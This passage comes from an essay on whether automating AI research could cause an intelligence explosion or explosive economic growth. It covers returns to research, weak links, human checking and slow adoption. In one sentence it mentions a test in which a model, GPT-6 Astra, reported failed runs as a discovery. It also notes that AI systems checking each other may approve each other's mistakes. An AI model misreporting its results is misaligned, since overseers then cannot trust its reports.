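The three cases are hard to tell apart in the first year. At an *r* of 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 55 months. That is physically impossible, so the formula can only describe the period before software nears its limits. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in Lermen's simplest model, where AI improves at a rate proportional to its current ability.

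In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and more extreme version, which Chalmers quotes. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research and the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the whole series ends after four years. This calculation assumes that a doubling always takes the same amount of research, so ideas never get harder to find and *r* is in effect infinite.

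An *r* below 1 needn't mean slow progress, because laboratories keep buying chips. If their computing power grows at a steady rate, then in the same model efficiency eventually grows *r*/(1 − *r*) times as fast as computing power. If *r* is 0.7 and computing power doubles every ten months, roughly the recent pace for Nvidia's chips, efficiency would double about every four months. Research would stop accelerating, but it would fade only if the supply of chips stopped growing.

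### More tasks and cheaper work

The calculation so far treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough mediocre ones can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this has an odd implication, which is that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

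Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing produces on those tasks. An AI that learns to plan experiments has gained capability, while one that writes the same code with half the computing has gained efficiency. Writing better code with the same computing also counts as efficiency, because quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task in Tadepalli's model. The model also assumes that people do the remaining tasks and that the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

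Progress in efficiency alone would run into the tasks that only people can do. How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and computing power is unlimited, research can exceed what the human staff could do alone by at most a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

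Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61. At that value, an AI that could do half the tasks would increase research at most sixfold, and one that could do 90% would increase it at most about 370-fold. These gains are large, but if AI capability stopped at 90% of tasks, making AI work cheaper could not raise research above that limit.

Progress in capability alone would not cause an explosion either. If a laboratory had 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more, teaching the AI to do more tasks would let the laboratory use those chips better, but total output could never exceed that of 2,000 researchers. As ideas got harder to find, this fixed workforce would make ever slower progress. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, because neither can make up for a lack of the other.

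Tadepalli estimates a separate return for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1. The return for efficiency, which is the same as *r*, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at AI companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. As continuously compounded rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

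The efficiency figure is an average of four estimates, and they disagree widely.

| What the estimate follows | Efficiency gain per year | *r* if this estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing needed to recognise images to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
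| Language-model improvements that help at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight because it concerns the cost of running AI, which determines how many artificial researchers a laboratory can have. But that estimate comes from a small group of models over a short period. If all four estimates had equal weight, the central estimate of *r* would be 0.92, below the threshold of 1 instead of above it. The last row is so low because most of the efficiency gains in that study came from changes that help only when models are very large. Estimates also vary by type of software, and Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

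The return for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. In symbols,

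return for capability = (*k* × *s* × *h*) / ((1 − σ) × *g*),

where *k* = 1.31 describes how work is spread over short and long tasks, *s* = 0.46 is the share due to software, *h* = 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the horizon and *g* = 0.86 is that of research effort.

This looks well above 1, but *k* comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Research projects can last for months, and these data don't show whether AI will master a three-month project as readily as it mastered an afternoon's work.

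Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by running 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for every input. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1, which produced an explosion. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it reflects ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more informative result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No simulation produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, but 85% did when it was in its fastest fifth.

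An *r* just above 1 would also make less difference than the word "explosion" suggests. In the simpler calculation with a first doubling of six months, AI would become a thousand times more efficient in about 49 months if *r* were 1.07, and in 60 months if *r* were exactly 1.

The model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, and including it could make an explosion less likely. Two other simplifications could have the opposite effect. The model assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks, and it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. A more basic weakness is that the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

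### Research that has to wait

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing everything twice, but a laboratory gains almost nothing from doing the same research twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models understate this problem. They allow for some duplicated effort but still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before knowing what to try next.

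AI research has the same problem. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so extra chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily finish any one of them sooner. A laboratory can't avoid this by trying every possible version of a large model at once, because there are far more versions than any computer could store. The researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Artificial researchers have some advantages here, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

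Better tools can let more researchers work usefully at once. Simulators let engineers test many designs together, and Anthropic has built software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If such tools improve at least as quickly as the research workforce grows, an explosion happens as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may still happen but take longer. If they improve too slowly, automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

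Suppose that, in the series for an *r* of 1.2, every doubling of efficiency needs at least one three-month round of experiments. From the seventh doubling on, efficiency would double every three months instead of ever more quickly, and a millionfold gain would take about 70 months instead of 50. That would still be very rapid change. To prevent it, the delays would have to be much longer, or get longer as models grew. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping.

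Experiments also need chips. If ten times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would get a tenth of the experiments. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully or learning from smaller ones, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. To estimate how well researchers can substitute for chips, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing as the prices of each changed. Tadepalli cites both of their results. When they counted all the computing used for research, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning extra researchers can largely replace missing chips. When they counted only experiments near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10, or effectively zero, meaning extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

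Much therefore depends on whether the important discoveries require huge experiments or can come from small ones. The estimate of *r* is also lower if growth in computing power for experiments contributed to past progress, because research inputs then grew faster than staff numbers did. Tadepalli gives a combined growth rate of 1.15 instead of 0.86, which would lower *r* from 1.07 to 0.8.

### How much AI speeds up research today

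AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much AI helps their own researchers, and the largest numbers are about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In March the company also asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using its best model with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was four times as much.

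Such answers are not very reliable. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a trial from early 2025 in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code researchers produce. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI multiplies the amount of code they produce by *M* without helping them with anything else, their total output rises by a factor of *M*^β. If they spent half their time on coding and now produce eight times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

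The answer stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can replace other work. Kwa lowers it to about 2.5, because AI writes longer programs than people do and helps most with code that matters least. The eightfold increase is also evidence about bottlenecks. If coding and other research work could not replace each other at all, researchers would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much code. Kwa concludes that σ for these two kinds of work is probably at least 0.5, which fits Tadepalli's 0.61.

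If a laboratory's researchers become 2.8 times as productive but it has the same number of chips, its progress speeds up by less than 2.8 times. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, and this gives a speed-up of about 1.8 times. By the same rule, researchers would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, and 66 times as productive to raise it tenfold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives a lower estimate, that AI makes coding about two times as fast, and mentions a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 times for all the labour in AI research.

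OpenAI has published figures on research activity but no estimate of the overall speed-up. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was below that of the people. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown a lot over that period, so the increase wasn't all due to AI. A day of an agent's work also isn't equal to a day of a researcher's. In the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

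METR made the most direct measurement between August and October 2026, when its staff studied Anthropic from the inside, using company data, interviews and test scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's account, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computing as a cause. AI alone would then have made progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is very close to Kwa's figure. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are rough, concern the same company and use different starting dates.

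Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when agents still did very little research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A doubled pace is therefore poor evidence of an explosion unless somebody can show, as METR tried to, how much of it came from AI. Even then, we couldn't work out *r* from it, because a company would see a speed-up when AI first took over its coding whether the feedback was going to build or fade. None of these companies has published how quickly the computing needed for a fixed result is falling in its best models.

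People still choose what to work on. In OpenAI's records, high-level planning made up a very small share of what agents produced. Anthropic tested its models' judgement by asking each one for the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated the model's step above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly.

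Anthropic argues that judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In one of its tests, Claude had to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, Claude agents spent 800 hours on a problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between the starting result and the best possible one. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

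## Why automating most tasks may raise output slowly

Faster AI research would give companies better AI, but their output also depends on other tasks. A phone company has to design its phones, build them, advertise them, sell them, and help customers use them. Suppose AI could produce a thousand excellent designs in an afternoon. The company would save its designers' salaries and might end up with a better phone. But it couldn't sell a thousand times as many phones, because its factories, shops and help desks could handle only about as many as before. Economists call tasks like these weak links. Production can't do without them, so their slowness limits total output however fast the other tasks become.

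In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) compares tasks to links in a chain. He argues that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong may have only a modest effect, because the other three still determine how much the chain can hold. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones points out that nobody has become 100 million times as productive. The computer can do an enormous calculation in a moment, but a person still has to decide which one to do next.

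### When some tasks become free

Economists describe weak links with a formula that combines the amounts of all the tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

Y = [α₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Each α stands for the importance of a task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which also appeared in Tadepalli's model of AI research. The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because it then becomes

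Y = 1 / (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …).

If AI makes the supply of the first task unlimited, α₁/Y₁ shrinks to zero. The other fractions stay the same, so output rises only to a ceiling. Amdahl's law has the same form, with time in place of amounts. There is a ceiling whenever σ is below 1. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of any one task would make total output unlimited.

The height of the ceiling depends on *s*, the share of all spending that goes to the tasks that become free. If the workers on all the other tasks stay where they are and nobody joins them, output rises by a factor of

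(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that making it free and infinitely good would raise total output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer.

Free software would also leave programmers with nothing to do, and this first formula ignores them. If they move to the remaining tasks, and do them as well as the people already there, those tasks have 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers. The total gain then has the same form as Tadepalli's limit on AI research:

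(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)).

| Share of spending on the tasks that become free | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, freed workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

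Because of weak links, an economy could automate a great many tasks with little gain in output, then grow very quickly as it automates the last ones. When σ is 0.5 and workers can move between tasks, output quadruples every time the share of work that people do halves. The first halving requires machines to take over half of all tasks. Going from 2% to 1% brings the same fourfold gain but requires automating only one more task in a hundred.

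The best-known estimates of a small rise in output assume that workers replaced by AI don't move into the remaining work. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs. The first formula gives this figure when σ is 0.2. If everyone whom AI replaced could do the remaining work equally well, the second formula would give 2.4 times the original output. The smaller figure is more realistic for the first few years, because an accountant can't become an electrician in a month. Over a generation, the economy should get closer to the larger figure.

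These results also depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of these studies gives an average of 0.3, and two more recent studies give values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits because the firms could also change which tasks they automated, which makes replacement look easier. In another of their examples, cognitive work that accounts for a third of GDP becomes unlimited. Output then rises by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level if σ is 0.75.

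The best evidence that σ is below 1 comes from computers. When σ is below 1, a task that becomes plentiful faster than everything else earns a shrinking share of income. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3.0% now, although there are far more of them and each is far more powerful.

As AI automates some tasks, spending moves towards work that is still scarce, which can benefit the people who do it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones observes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. He expects wages to fall in jobs that AI can do entirely, such as driving for Uber.

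Weak links may delay the benefits of AI more than the harms, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. Jones warns that an AI with superhuman programming skills could help somebody attack the financial system, even if AI was adding very little to growth.

### What seventy years of automation did

To find out how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines had done in each decade. No statistical office records this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the chatbot listed a hundred or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that had existed throughout the period. For carmakers, these might include assembling engines and fitting windscreens. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals.

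By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share done by people fell from 67% to 19%, a relative decline of about 1.7% a year. With σ at 0.3, the second formula implies that this decline should raise labour productivity by about 2.4% a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate from official data that it grew by 2.3% a year, which leaves no growth to be explained by other sources, such as people getting better at their tasks. They find this less strange than it sounds, because a graduate in 1950 could probably write an essay about as well as a graduate today who has no computer.

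Automating a task raises output gradually. A firm replaces a clerk with a machine when the two cost the same, so output doesn't change that day. It rises in later years because the machine keeps improving and the clerk hardly does. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at this rate but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. Productivity would have risen by about 12% instead of about 140%. The looms and telephone exchanges of 1950 might have become extremely fast, but the tasks people still did would have held production back. In similar calculations for individual industries, with no new tasks automated after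 1987, carmaking lost at least 57% of its later productivity growth, retail at least 50% and the computer industry at least 20%.

The 87% figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. If the true speed was half what ChatGPT estimated, machines' minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the figure would no longer be supported. The loss also depends on σ. At 0.1 it is at least 57%, and at 0.5 it exceeds 100%, which would mean that productivity fell. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti put the loss at essentially all of the growth and called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. It seems safer to conclude that most productivity growth depended on machines spreading to new tasks than to rely on the exact figure.

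The finding supports economists who doubt that much better machines will bring much growth if they only do the same tasks. It also supports those who expect AGI to speed up growth, because it makes growth depend on how quickly machines take over new tasks, and AGI would be able to take over nearly all the intellectual ones.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti used the same model to simulate the future. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. Some of the extra output pays for research that improves the machines again, but weak links slow each round.

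In one simulation, AI continues the past trend, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant, a difference few of them would notice.

In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, with a lead of 9.5 points a year. In the paper's March version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth is faster in the simulations Jones presented in May, reaching 13% by 2040 in this scenario, according to the blog Bayesian Investor. That is more than any rich country has sustained, but less than half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

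Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It plays a similar part to *r* in AI research, and growth explodes if it is above 1. With numbers from the data, it is approximately

Φ = [0.5% + *x*/(1 − σ)] / 3%,

where *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the yearly rate at which people improve at their tasks, and 3% is the starting growth rate of total output. In the slow simulation *x* is 1.7%, and the full model gives a Φ of 0.95. In the fast one *x* is about 4% and Φ is about 2. The slow future is therefore only just below the threshold, and a slightly higher rate of automation would put it above. But growth would still take many decades to accelerate, because near the threshold each round of feedback adds very little.

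Jones and Tonetti also tried different assumptions about the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of them, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the slow simulation, these paths look the same for about 75 years, so near-future data could not show which path the economy was on. Jones and Tonetti think that, for at least several decades, people may still have to do some tasks, such as rewiring an old building, teaching a kindergarten class, or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night.

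Even if some tasks always need people, the economy could change a great deal before those tasks slow its growth. Suppose machines made 95% of all work effectively free, and everyone moved to the other 5%. With σ at 0.3, output would rise about 72-fold. If this took 20 years, growth would average 24% a year, meeting Clancy and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. Growth would then slow. Anyone who expects AI to change the economy slowly therefore needs to show that automation itself will be slow, not only that some jobs will always need a person.

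### How fast will the human share shrink?

At the historical rate, the share of tasks that people do halves about every 40 years. With σ at 0.3, each halving multiplies output per person by up to 2.7, which is equivalent to growth of up to 2.5% a year. If AI halved the share in five years, with σ unchanged, growth could reach 22% a year.

Bayesian Investor expects something like this and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that can learn many different tasks. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. On this reading, the slow simulation implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later, and that difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth. After 2030, the remaining weak links would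 be things like energy rather than human labour.

The point about the data is good, because a trend from before modern AI can't rule out a later break. The forecast about robots is much less certain, and a seventy-year record is better evidence than a prediction about the next four years. Energy could also be a severe weak link, even in an economy that no longer needed workers.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises the model's structure instead. Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, so a discovery about tractors has the same effect as one about AI. But firms have a strong incentive to aim their research at the tasks that limit production, because improving those is most valuable. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment.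 Finally, it assigns each task either to a person or to a machine, but AI might also make people faster at the tasks they keep, which would strengthen the weak links without automating them.

Each of these changes could speed up growth. But firms have always had reason to work on their worst bottlenecks, and growth stayed near 2% anyway, so the historical data already include some of this effect. Coey admits that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a model that includes them.

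### An explosion within six years

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a model that includes several of the missing parts. It treats software research, chip research and the rest of the economy separately, and each can help the others. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more AI. Extra output also pays for more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In one simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

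Davidson and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the model, reports that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth and 8% would be enough to double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to chip research have diminished much more slowly than returns to other research.

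These thresholds are so low mainly because the model sets σ at 1, which removes weak links. Suppose AI does tasks that account for 20% of spending, and the amount of work it does increases tenfold, twice. If σ is 1, output rises by 58% each time. If σ is 0.5, output rises by 22% the first time but only 2% the second, because the first increase cuts AI's share of spending from 20% to about 2%. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and accept that it would make AI-driven growth trail off.

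| Assumption | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues, six-year simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.3 | 1 |
| Research | One stock of ideas for all machines | Separate research sectors that speed each other up |
| Pace of automation | Follows the past record of all business or of the computer industry | AI does all software research and 5% of other tasks from the start |
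| Can human tasks limit output? | Yes | No |

American history makes a σ of 1 hard to believe for the economy as a whole. When σ is 1, each task keeps a fixed share of spending however cheap it becomes. If machines took over more than 70% of the tasks that people did in 1950, as ChatGPT's estimates imply, workers' share of income should have fallen from about 65% to below 20% with a σ of 1. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it was still 58% in 2023. The growth rate didn't explode either, although machines took over far more than 13% of human work.

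The six-year result is therefore best read as an estimate of how strong the feedback could be if nothing slowed it. Davidson and colleagues call it an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calibration and say bottlenecks are important. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode. But they show that AI can overcome the dampening if it keeps automating new tasks fast enough. The same is true in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, so the two teams disagree less than their headline results suggest. They differ over how much weak links limit growth now and how soon AI will remove them.

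### Would people still have to check the work?

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, but automation also creates new ones, such as repairing computers. AI has already created a lot of checking. When GPT-6 Astra reported failed runs as a discovery in Hong and colleagues' test, someone who understood the experiment had to notice this. If people have to check everything AI produces, checking could be the weak link that remains after AI can do all the other work.

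Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking is already replacing intelligence as the main limit on growth. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper and AI learns more, but checking the result takes people's time and experience, which can't grow nearly as fast. They think this explains why AI first became popular for conversation, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. A plan for a new hospital is harder to check, because a serious mistake might not show for years.

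Suppose a lawyer used to spend ten hours on a contract and now spends one hour checking a contract that AI wrote. The lawyer can handle ten times as many contracts, and even a perfect, instant drafting machine could not raise that number. If checking took five hours, the lawyer could handle only twice as many. The limit might be lower still for longer and more complicated work, because a checker may have to repeat much of the reasoning to be sure of the answer.

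The supply of good checkers could also shrink. People usually learn to recognise a bad contract by drafting ordinary ones for years, which is the work firms can hand to AI first. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". Senior experts may make it worse by turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because similar systems tend to have the same blind spots and may approve each other's mistakes. The danger is real when one language model reviews another's legal argument, but much smaller when the checker works in a completely different way. Proof-checking software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so people only have to make sure that it proves the right theorem. Programmers can run tests on code, and engineers can load a beam until it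 breaks. Human checking is most likely to remain a weak link where no such test exists or where the test takes years.

Checking also differs from the other weak links because a firm can skip it. A phone company can't sell phones without a factory, but it can publish a manual that nobody has checked. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to skip checks, so that measured output rises quickly while hidden mistakes accumulate. Checking would then do little to slow measured growth, except where customers, courts or insurers insist on it, but the growth would be worth less than it seemed. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists legal liability and the costs of checking and quality control among the reasons AI may be able to do a task without replacing the person who does it.

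Even if human checkers were always needed, and checking made up the last 5% of work, the earlier calculation would apply and output could still rise many times over before it reached the limit. Further growth would depend on how much each person could check. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend tools that record what AI agents do and why, and simulated practice for beginners who can no longer learn on routine jobs.

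## Experiments, factories and adoption: why use can lag behind ability

A firm can own a machine that does a job well and still take years to benefit much from it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", base most of their argument on this delay. Weak links hold back output because machines still do some tasks badly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long wait even for tasks that machines do well, because firms have to learn where a new machine fails, rearrange their work around it, and persuade customers, insurers and regulators to accept it.

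*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and puts its transformative effects decades away. It combines a description of today's AI, a forecast and some advice, and the advice can be hard to separate from the forecast. Some of the slowness it forecasts comes from practices it also advises firms and governments to protect, such as keeping people in charge of what AI systems do.

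### Four stages, each with its own speed

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into four stages. Invention produces a new method, and innovation turns it into a product. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is the wider change in work, rules and habits that makes the product worthwhile. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, give a separate measure and separate obstacles for each stage.

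| Stage | Example from AI | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Innovation | An editor that writes code | Trials of how much it helps users | Products that usually work but aren't reliable |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and worries about safety |
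| Diffusion | Software made to fit each user | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, and changing laws and norms |

A good result at one stage is weak evidence about the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. In hospitals, the gap between test results and real performance can be dangerous. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Second Thoughts, report that in real hospitals the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospital managers who have read about this will want to test the next tool for longer.

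Developers also learn from how their products are used. Much of what a good employee knows isn't in anyone's files, because it is a trade secret or the way one office does things. So a company has to release a product, see where it fails and build a better one. Suppose a warehouse management system needs five rounds of this, and each version takes four years to sell, install and use. The system will take 20 years to perfect, even if engineers can write each version in a week. Self-driving cars took about two decades for this reason. Some rounds are slow because societies restrict experiments on people, as they do with new drugs.

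The September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, adds that earlier software has already taken many of the easy gains. The remaining gains often come slowly because of regulation or an institution that nobody can reform. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of not replacing it is enormous.

This argument depends most on the length of a round, which varies widely between kinds of work. A round may take about four years for a hospital system, but automatic tests can check a program in seconds, and AI companies can run such tests millions of times without any customers.

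### What they concede and what would change their minds

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if such AI came into use within ten years, the result would not be normal and their view would have failed. The *AI 2027* group accepts that AI will be a normal technology until about the time strong AGI arrives, with firms handing over tasks gradually and people moving to other work.

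They still disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a laboratory can't build it by making language models larger, because an AI's ability depends on its surroundings as well as on the machine. By this standard, an AI that has never worked in a hospital can't yet do hospital work, however well it scores on medical exams.

They treat recursive self-improvement as the greatest threat to their view. They don't expect it to produce superintelligence, since an AI can't speed up a clinical trial or a planning office by redesigning itself. But they admit in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, and that they would then probably be completely wrong. Narayanan kept this condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July talk to AI researchers. He said the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement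 breaks the pattern, and that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In August the pair reported from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, a list of their main essays. They have not retreated since, and in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), an October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, Narayanan argued that past revolutions are close enough to AI to provide a road map.

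The guide also says that an impressive new model should not make readers doubt the view, because the view concerns AI's effects, not its abilities. This is consistent, but it means that few early signs could count against the view. Strong AGI in wide use would refute it, but by then a warning would no longer be useful. To address this, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their tests of AI agents into a warning system that reports when AI becomes capable enough to have large effects in a particular field.

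One prediction in the joint statement already looks too cautious. Both groups thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by late 2026 it was making important discoveries, at least in mathematics.

### Forty years from the power station to the factory

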